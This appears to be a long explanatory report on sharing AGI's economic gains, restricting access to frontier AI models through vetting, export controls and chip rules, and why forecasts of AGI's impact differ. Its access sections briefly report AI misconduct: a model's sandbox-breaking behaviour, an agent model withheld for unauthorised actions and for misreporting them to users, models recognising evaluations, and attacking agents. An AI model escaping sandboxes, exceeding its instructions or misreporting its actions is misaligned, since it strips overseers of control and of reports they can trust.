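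Which countries gain also depends on who owns the AI and the infrastructure it runs on. If a Kenyan company replaces its accountants with AI that runs in an American data centre, the money it used to pay in local wages goes abroad. The Kenyan company may still gain, but Kenya's government can't easily tax the AI company's profits to help the accountants. A country with its own chips, power stations and AI companies would keep more of the income.

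The opposing argument is that cheap expertise is most valuable where experts are scarcest. An AI that diagnoses illness as well as a good doctor would add far more in a district with one doctor for 20,000 people than in a city full of them. AI could also give small firms legal and engineering advice they could never otherwise afford, and Amodei's dream scenario of 20% growth in developing economies depends on such gains. But cheap advice can't replace roads, medicines or reliable electricity, so it would help most in countries that already have them. Poor countries could therefore gain a lot in health and education while falling behind in income.

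### Ways to share the gains

Taxing capital is the most direct remedy. Trammell and Patel favour a global tax that rises with wealth, because owners could move their assets out of any one country that taxed them heavily. Getting countries to cooperate is difficult. More than 130 agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies, but in January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from its main provisions. High taxes on ordinary investment returns could also discourage people from building the machines that produce the gains, though taxes on unusually high profits avoid much of this problem.

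In Jackson and Kanik's model, when a single company controls AI, its profits are at first too small for a tax on them to compensate the workers AI replaces, so the government must also tax the highly paid people who build AI. Later, taxing the profits alone is enough. As AI improves, the tax rate needed to keep replaced workers at their old standard of living rises and then falls, but the rate needed to give every worker an equal share in the gains keeps rising. The model assumes that taxes don't affect how much people work, so it probably makes redistribution look easier than it would be.

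A public ownership fund buys or receives shares and pays the returns to citizens. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. Such a fund gives people without savings a stake in companies' success, but it has to acquire the shares before they become very expensive. Politicians can also cut the payments, as Alaska's governor did when he roughly halved the dividend in 2016. The United States has made a small start on wider ownership by putting $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028.

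Under a windfall clause, which researchers at Oxford proposed in 2020, an AI company promises to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. If it promised half of everything above $1 trillion a year and then made $3 trillion, it would give away $1 trillion, or about $120 for each person on Earth. A company risks little by making this promise while such profits look unlikely, but it has a strong incentive to escape the promise once it earns them. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in October 2025 and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26% instead.

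Cash transfers would reach people who can't find work, whatever the reason. Karger and colleagues asked about a universal basic income of $1,000 a month for every American adult, funded by a 15% sales tax. It would cost over $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP, and economists expected it to reduce labour force participation by two percentage points. That drop would be a serious problem while employers still needed workers, but a much smaller one if AGI could do their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people living on such payments would depend on the government.

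Cheap universal access would give everyone the use of AI instead of money. That access could be worth a lot. LEAP's experts predict that if progress is rapid, American chatbot users in 2030 will on average want about $1,500 to give up AI for a month. But a translator who loses her job to AI still needs money for rent, and she can't easily earn it with a free chatbot if all her former clients have one too.

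Economists in the survey preferred more targeted help. Of these economists, 71.8% supported retraining for displaced workers, 37.4% supported the basic income and 13.7% supported a guaranteed government job. Among the public, 47.9% supported the basic income and 57.1% supported the job guarantee. Retraining makes sense if AI replaces workers in some occupations but not others, but several economists doubted that it could keep up with rapid progress.

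Companies have mostly offered proposals. In 2025 Amodei said the solution would involve taxes on people like him, and perhaps on AI companies specifically (quoted in Jackson and Kanik). In 2026 OpenAI suggested that governments could rely more on taxes on capital, including higher taxes on the largest capital gains. The economists surveyed gave a 10% chance that the United States would adopt the retraining policy by the end of 2026, and less than 1% for either the basic income or the job guarantee, neither of which it had adopted by late 2026.

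## Who can use the most capable AI systems today?

In most countries, anyone who pays for a subscription can use a model close to the best that exists. The leading companies reserve their models' strongest abilities in hacking and biology for organisations they have vetted. Government restrictions mostly apply to the chips needed to build such models, though an American order in June 2026 also took two finished models offline for 18 days. These limits may not last long, because models that anyone can download have been only a few months behind the best ones.

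### Five kinds of access

| Who can use the model | Example from 2026 | What this can prevent | What it can't prevent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone who downloads it (open weights) | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Very little | Users removing its safeguards and running it unobserved |
| Paying customers, with refusals | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | Casual misuse, and repeated misuse from one account | Misuse by people who trick the model into answering |
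| Vetted organisations | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Misuse by strangers | Misuse by a vetted organisation's staff, or by someone who steals a login |
| The developer's own staff | GPT-6.1 Astra | Misuse by customers | Theft, misuse by insiders and accidents during testing |
| Whoever a government allows | Claude Mythos 5 in June | Lawful use by everyone else | Use of copies or rival models beyond the government's reach |

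A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. They still need hardware to run it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that GLM-5.4, a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, has 750 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, or at least six of Nvidia's H200 chips. Few people own that much hardware, but a company or a criminal group could rent it.

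If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 uses programs called classifiers to block requests to break into systems or write attack code, as well as most biology research. An older Claude model answers those requests instead. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, and if people were making similar requests, more than half of the earlier blocks probably stopped nothing dangerous.

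Vetted users get a version of the same model that blocks fewer requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model and cost the same, so access to the less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, depends on vetting rather than price. Security teams and life scientists apply through separate programmes, and Anthropic normally keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse. Business customers outside these programmes can still use Mythos 5.2 indirectly, through a product that scans code for security flaws.

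OpenAI checks identities and sorts users into tiers, and users in higher tiers get more powerful features. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, the company expanded this system in April from a small pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most advanced model, but did not release it to the public. Nolan (2026) reports that the company feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. It named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which were to use the model for defensive work. More than 40 other organisations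 also received access, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that the project's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, an average of about 200 each. The company was adding about 150 organisations. The count is Anthropic's own, and the flaws must be fixed before anyone is protected. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave some outside support, saying that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

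By mid-June, Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, to the public. Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted partners. The public had waited only about two months for most of what Anthropic had withheld.

### The American order of 12 June

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A company that sells to the public can't easily check every user's nationality, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

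The government was worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading companies, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

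The government never published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) infers that the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers, but had never used one to deny all foreigners access to an AI model.

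The letter that ended the suspension supports this reading. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on 30 June that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports or "deemed exports". Under American law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States is a deemed export, so the order could apply to Anthropic's staff.

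The government had let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again the week before. DW reports that the government lifted the remaining restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### OpenAI's limited releases

During the suspension, OpenAI restricted one of its own models. GPT-5.6 Sol went first to about 20 partners approved by Washington, according to Constantin's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this at the Trump administration's request.

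It isn't clear how much control the government had. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) republished a July CNBC report in which two unnamed people said the administration had begun deciding who could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't give approval for private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can agree to an informal request without needing formal approval.

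GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model to paying customers after a short period of access limited to selected organisations. But it reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a group of testers and planned to offer them to more defenders later.

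OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of unauthorised behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was also dissatisfied with how the model reported its actions to users. Vetting customers would not have prevented the unauthorised behaviour, because an honest customer's agent could still exceed its instructions.

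GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. TechRadar's *OpenAI just launched GPT-6.2* says it is available to paid subscribers and through OpenAI's API, but not to free accounts.

### Controls on chips

Export controls on chips work one step earlier, by limiting who can build a powerful model. The United States loosened these controls in January 2026 and tightened them in November. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that in January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to send chips such as the H200 to China. BIS now judges each application separately. Exporters must show that there are enough chips for American buyers, have an independent American laboratory test the shipment, and make sure the buyer screens its remote users.

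Remote users matter because a company can train a model on chips it does not own. The November rule on chips rented in foreign data centres took effect on the 19th. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. The limit also applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American-owned companies that report their shipments.

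The set amount equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Leading developers train on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the limit is a serious obstacle to building a frontier model. But 750 H200s could run about 125 copies of a model the size of GLM-5.4, so the rule restricts training much more than use.

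BIS also used the rule to abolish the Biden administration's export control on model weights, which nobody had enforced. To cut off access to another finished model, the government would probably have to send an individual order like the one in June.

The new rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. People familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the gap between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 is already late and could also slip into 2027. These predictions came from unnamed sources in the rule's first days, and BIS could still approve some rentals. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027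 to obtain permission. Technology policy specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

### How long a restriction lasts

Several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.AI, publish their models' weights, so their progress affects access everywhere. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

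If the institute's figure applied to Mythos Preview, people could have downloaded a model with similar hacking abilities by some point between early August and early November 2026. After that, restricting Mythos Preview would have done little to keep those abilities from a determined attacker. With the same gap, people could download a model comparable to the more capable Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, by some time between March and June 2027. A company that replaces its newest model every few months can keep the newest one scarce indefinitely, even though each level of ability is scarce only temporarily.

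The gap may be longer for a withheld model. Some developers improve their models by training them on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, and they can't do this with a model they can't access. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and blamed Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would slow some Chinese companies' smaller updates first, while limits on rented chips would greatly affect the training of new flagship models. If both measures work, the gap in 2027 will be longer than the estimates from the first half of 2026.

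Test scores can also make the gap look smaller than it is, since a model may match another on short tasks and still fail at a long attack on a real network. But attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model if they can steal the restricted one or get past its safeguards.

### Could a government block a release?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds, a stricter measure than most of those taken in 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance by 2030.

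Forecasters who expected governments to restrict the release of AI models early thought Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos showed that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. They also pointed to powers under the EU's AI Act, due to take effect in August 2026, that let the European Commission demand that a model be restricted or withdrawn. Those who expected restrictions later thought that companies' own restraint would make government action unnecessary, or that governments would regulate how people use AI rather than its release.

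The survey closed on 10 June, two days before the order against Anthropic. That order didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models. GPT-5.6 Sol comes closer because the government intervened before the public release, but OpenAI was responding to a request, not an order. After seeing the American government issue an order and make a request within a month, the same forecasters would probably now expect a formal restriction sooner.

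## Is AGI's power a good reason to restrict access to it?

AGI's power is a good reason to restrict certain abilities, such as designing a pandemic virus, for as long as society lacks adequate defences against them. It is a much weaker reason to limit AGI as a whole to a few people, since they would then hold the power that others fear, and AI software tends to spread anyway. How much to restrict access depends on disputed facts, especially whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

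### One attacker among many users

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could close physics departments or confiscate glass, but the secret would get out, and some of the world's billions of people would use it. Humanity was lucky that a real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

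Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes far better at policing and global cooperation. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

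The earlier argument about misuse also applies to access. If a tiny share of people would cause mass harm, AGI would let any user try, and society could not stop every attempt, then the expected number of disasters grows with the number of users. In an invented example, if 1 user in 10 million would attempt mass harm and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, a billion users would produce, on average, 100 attempts and one success. With only 10,000 vetted users, the average would fall to 0.00001 successes, even if the vetting were no better than choosing people at random.

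That comparison assumes that everyone else has no alternative. If 1% of the billion could still use an equally capable open-weight model, the expected number of successes would be 0.01, a thousand times higher than with the vetted users alone. Better defences could also keep the expected number to 0.01 with all billion users having access, if only 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeded.

The value of restriction also depends on how much damage a single successful attack can do. Bostrom compares two weapons, either of which five semi-skilled people could build in a year. If the weapon is a bulky, low-yield nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If it is a germ that can kill billions after one release, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. The argument for restriction is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for most cyberattacks, from which people can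 recover.

Bostrom's general remedy would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, which goes far beyond vetting customers. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. These would protect people whether or not an attacker had used AI.

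### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, and some dangers become apparent only after release. Publishing can therefore make a mistake permanent, which is a reason to keep the most capable models closed.

Supporters of open models accept the first premise. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by Meta, the French developer Mistral, Nvidia, Microsoft and many other companies, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. Testing before release only partly addresses the second premise because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

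However, permanence matters only if the model gives people a dangerous ability they couldn't already get. In a July statement for Anthropic, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He opposes banning open weights and wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass mandatory safety tests. That seems better than a ban, but he admits the tests would have to be global to work. A Chinese developer that skipped them could publish weights for anyone to download.

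### A head start for defenders

AI that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. If defenders get it first, they can fix the flaws before attackers find them, so developers should give defenders early access and make everyone else wait. Anthropic followed this reasoning in Project Glasswing.

There was a real head start, at least in cyber ability. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that independent evaluations found Claude Mythos Preview substantially better at cyber tasks than any other model at the time. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, one of the two most capable Chinese models, scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on a test called ExploitBench.

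But repairs take time. If defenders had 10,000 flaws to fix and managed 1,500 a month, a four-month lead would leave 4,000 unfixed. Fixes to widely used software do protect people outside the programme if they install them.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried to analyse the July attack with hosted AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials private. Vetting Hugging Face in advance could have prevented the block, but an organisation can't always predict that it will need access in an emergency.

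The open letter argues that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to those of attackers. Amodei agrees that open models have many benefits but thinks broad access could easily help attackers more than defenders. The Hugging Face case supports giving more defenders access, but it doesn't show that giving everyone access would make defenders safer, because attackers would also get the model.

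### Why AI is harder to contain than uranium

Countries have had some success limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. When Bostrom wrote, more than 70 years after Hiroshima, only nine states had them, and no terrorist group was believed to have ever had one. If AGI could be as destructive, and if controls on AI could work as well, governments should control it in the same way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed a plan for deterring a race to superintelligence, want governments to track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards against misuse.

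The weak premise is that controls on AI could work as well as nuclear controls. Nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium and plutonium, which are hard to produce and can be tracked. But the basic techniques for building AI are widely known, and a stolen model is a file that anyone can copy.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, adds in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a given level of AI gets cheaper over time. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Eventually, inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Within a couple of years, she says, a high-end laptop can often do what once required a world-class computing cluster. If an ability costs $100 million to develop and the cost falls tenfold each year, it costs $100,000 three years later.

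Chip controls can still affect who trains the most advanced models, since training them takes enormous numbers of chips. Toner thinks the controls are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but that they are a much more realistic way to limit the number of frontier developers. The nuclear comparison therefore gives some support to slowing a rival country's progress towards AGI, but little to the hope of keeping AGI away from terrorists for decades after someone has built it.

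### Power for the gatekeeper

Restricting access to AGI leaves it with a few people. If it gives them a large advantage, and nobody can be sure they will use it well, restriction reduces the risk of misuse by outsiders but increases the risk of misuse by the people in charge. In an extreme case, exclusive access could help insiders stage a coup. AGI's power therefore strengthens the case against restriction as much as the case for it.

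Advocates of open models make a similar point about companies. Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and their co-signatories write that closed models could fail or be misused without outsiders noticing, and that "concentrating advanced AI capabilities behind a small number of closed models compounds that risk". They say competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity, accelerate innovation and diffusion, and enable sovereignty", according to Fortune (2026). The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions on open AI currently threaten innovation and liberty more than open AI threatens security.

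But open weights don't distribute power equally, because whoever owns more chips can run more copies. Allowing open weights also doesn't make anyone publish their best model. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Published models limit a gatekeeper's advantage if they are nearly as good as the best closed ones. Sharing the best models among several independent institutions, the safeguard against coups mentioned earlier, would provide some of the same protection with far fewer users.

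### Who loses access

Small hospitals, independent researchers and companies in poorer countries often lack the security departments, lawyers and contacts at AI developers that large companies have. If access depends on passing a developer's vetting, restrictions are likely to exclude many people who would use the model well. This happened with Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* notes that researchers outside the project could use only public models. The American order in June then shut out foreigners solely because of their nationality.

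Cheap AI could help such people defend themselves. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) suggests that AI agents could carry out penetration tests (simulated attacks that reveal weaknesses) for organisations that can't afford to hire experts. But it concludes that autonomous agents seem to help attackers most. Many users could run only small open-weight models, which are usually less capable than the best hosted ones.

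How much people lose depends on what developers restrict. A Kenyan accounting firm would lose a great deal if it couldn't use AGI at all, but almost nothing if AGI refused to design viruses. If someone else used AGI to start a pandemic, people in poorer countries would have fewer hospital beds and less access to vaccines than people in richer ones. They therefore have strong reason to oppose broad restrictions, but would probably benefit from narrow ones.

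### Can outsiders check the danger?

A company that sells access to closed models gains if governments restrict its open competitors. It also knows far more than outsiders about what its models can do. Outsiders therefore have good reason to distrust its warnings unless someone independent can check them.

David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, wrote in July that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. The writer Mike Masnick (2026) was unconvinced. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, he accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Amodei does want to stop industrial-scale distillation, which has helped Chinese developers build their models cheaply.

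Many supporters of open models have commercial interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined the open letter even though they, like Anthropic, still depend on closed models. Warning about AI's risks can also hurt a company's business. A Financial Times analysis, republished as *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), found that 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. Critics blamed such warnings for helping to trigger the June order, which took Anthropic's best models offline. A possible commercial motive is therefore a reason to test a company's claims, but not to assume they are false.

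Independent testers can measure whether a model is good at hacking or biology. It is harder to measure its marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) found too little research to establish the marginal risk of open models, and proposed a framework for assessing it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps.

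Someone might claim that publishing a model's weights would lead to more ransomware attacks on hospitals, in which criminals lock files and demand payment. To assess this claim, investigators would first specify who might attack and how. They would then estimate how often attacks would happen without the model and how well hospitals' existing defences cope. Next, they would look for evidence that the published weights would make more or worse attacks possible, and estimate how hard those extra attacks would be to stop. Finally, they would state their assumptions and uncertainty.

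More than two years later, such evidence is still scarce. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says most evaluations don't compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models. This seriously weakens any claim that a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

However, an unproven risk may still be large. Waiting for proof is reasonable if the likely harm is more spam, but not if it is a pandemic. Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide a gradual increase in danger. If every release makes attacks 10% more harmful, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases attacks are 2.6 times as harmful. Investigators should also compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before the first model was released.

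### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, offer the most developed alternative to restriction. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments should focus on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. If open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, they say, keeping dangerous abilities scarce would require ever stricter controls, perhaps including licences for new models and limits on where researchers may work. Even these controls could fail if a single discovery made training much cheaper.

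Their main precedent is cybersecurity. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping websites. Society responded with better software, automated testing and payments to people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Programs that find flaws far faster than any human have been free to download for years, and defenders have benefited from them because they know their own systems better than attackers do.

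Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that restrictions can block unforeseen benefits. The US government once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. For biology, they recommend screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which would help against any attacker.

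*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling how AI spreads gets harder as more developers build advanced systems, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. But it describes adaptation as a complement to those controls, not a replacement.

The journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it gains dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect. He thinks this justifies extraordinary measures such as stopping companies from releasing products. He is right that nobody can prepare a specific defence against an unknown ability. General defences such as backups and disease monitoring would still help, but they might not be enough.

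Amodei's objection is that AI could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the practical obstacles described earlier, such as the need for specialised equipment, but AGI might help an attacker overcome some of them, and screening DNA orders works only if the attacker needs to order DNA.

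Resilience also requires governments to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the United States government has done little. It would have to pass laws, spend money and help thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies improve their security, whereas the executive can impose a restriction with a single decision. When a dangerous model is about to come out, a flawed restriction may protect people better than an unfunded resilience programme. But if the government doesn't use the delay to build resilience, people will be just as exposed when the restriction fails.

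Neither adaptation nor restricted access deals well with loss of control. Toner says her case for adaptation doesn't extend to AI takeover, because humanity has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than people. Restricting which customers get access wouldn't solve the problem, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still inside OpenAI.

### Between open and closed

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes keeping less capable systems broadly accessible. People could use the most capable permitted systems only through hosted services or access agreements, with identity checks, activity logs and the possibility of losing access. The proposal would also bar anyone from building or deploying systems above a final capability limit.

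AGI would be good at many things, so limiting access based on its overall capability would shut out students as well as terrorists. Limiting specific abilities, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, is more precise, but it doesn't work reliably for open-weight models.

Toner supports time-limited head starts. She calls the time between when an AI ability first appears and when it becomes widely available an adaptation buffer. During that time, governments could help power companies and hospitals prepare for AI-assisted attacks, stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against many viruses. Delaying open releases or predicting dangerous abilities sooner would lengthen the buffer. Toner warns that the approach could still fail if AI advances very quickly or defences take too long to build. A head start with no end date or no plan for using the time would become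 an ordinary restriction.

Developers could also publish the weights of older models once people can download something equally capable. This would add little risk, and it would give researchers and small companies cheap tools that are only months behind the best. But if every developer waited for somebody else to publish first, nobody would publish. Publishing weights after a fixed delay, perhaps with an exception for models with dangerous biological abilities, would avoid this problem.

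The remaining proposal is public oversight of who gets access. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) favours verified access for defenders and contrasts a small closed circle with OpenAI's programme for thousands of vetted defenders. With more users, organisations have more chances to check one another's results. An independent body could go further by publishing its criteria, explaining refusals, hearing appeals and reserving places for foreign researchers and public hospitals.

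Broader access would add some risk, but perhaps not much. In the invented example, raising the number of vetted users from 10,000 to a million increases the expected number of successful attacks to 0.001, which is still a thousandth of the figure for a billion users. Developers could therefore admit many more people and keep most of the protection. The oversight body would also need limits, because a government could use it to reward allies or exclude critics.

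### Which facts would decide the question

| Question | Favours restriction | Favours open access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is attack easier than defence? | One attack can kill millions, and a defence takes years | Defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers use them |
| How quickly can others imitate the best models? | It takes them years | It takes them weeks or months |
| Can people trust the gatekeeper? | Independent bodies can inspect it and overrule it | It decides in secret and gains from keeping others out |
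| How much danger does the model add? | It gives novices abilities they couldn't get before | People can already get similar help elsewhere |

Whether AGI's power justifies restricting access depends on the field. The case for restriction is strongest in biology. In cybersecurity, the case for long restrictions is weaker because defenders can use the same tools, but giving defenders a head start is still valuable where systems are slow to repair. For teaching, translation and most office work, the danger from individual users is small enough to favour open access. Restrictions will be hard to maintain if open-weight models stay only a few months behind the restricted ones.

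The hardest case would be an ability that is easy to copy, devastating to use and almost impossible to defend against. Open access would then be extremely dangerous, but restricting customers' access would soon fail. The only ways to prevent a disaster would be to stop developers from creating the ability, or to watch people closely enough to catch anyone who tried to use it.

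## Why do forecasts of AGI's impact differ so much?

Forecasters answer differently worded questions, compare AGI with different events in history, and multiply together guesses about steps that nobody has observed. Even people who expect the same events may disagree about whether those events would be good. Long debates have changed few minds, largely because the two sides assume different things about how quickly the world can change.

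### How the question is worded

In the latest AI Impacts survey, the forecast date was 2042 for machines that can do every task and 2098 for machines taking over every occupation. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 56 years apart.

The gap was even larger in 2023, when the dates were 2047 and 2116. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* points out differences between the two sets of questions. People who answered about occupations first had to consider particular jobs, which may have reminded them of obstacles. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of half a century. Many respondents probably have no date in mind beforehand and base their answer on whatever the question makes them think of, which is a reason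 not to rely heavily on either date.

Forecasts also differ because they define catastrophe differently. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. Its 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or as the population staying below 1 million or world GDP below $1 trillion for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people lived comfortably under AI rulers for ever would not count, but it could count under AI Impacts' question, which includes a permanent and severe loss of human power. One reader of the Institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Someone with that view could consistently answer 4%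 to a question about extinction and 20% to one about extremely bad outcomes.

Readers can also misunderstand a forecast. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has since corrected its report to clarify that the 23% for rapid AI progress, discussed earlier, is a share of panellists.

### Which past events resemble AGI

Nobody has built AGI before, so forecasters have no record of how often it turns out badly. They usually start from a set of past cases they consider similar, called a reference class, and adjust from there.

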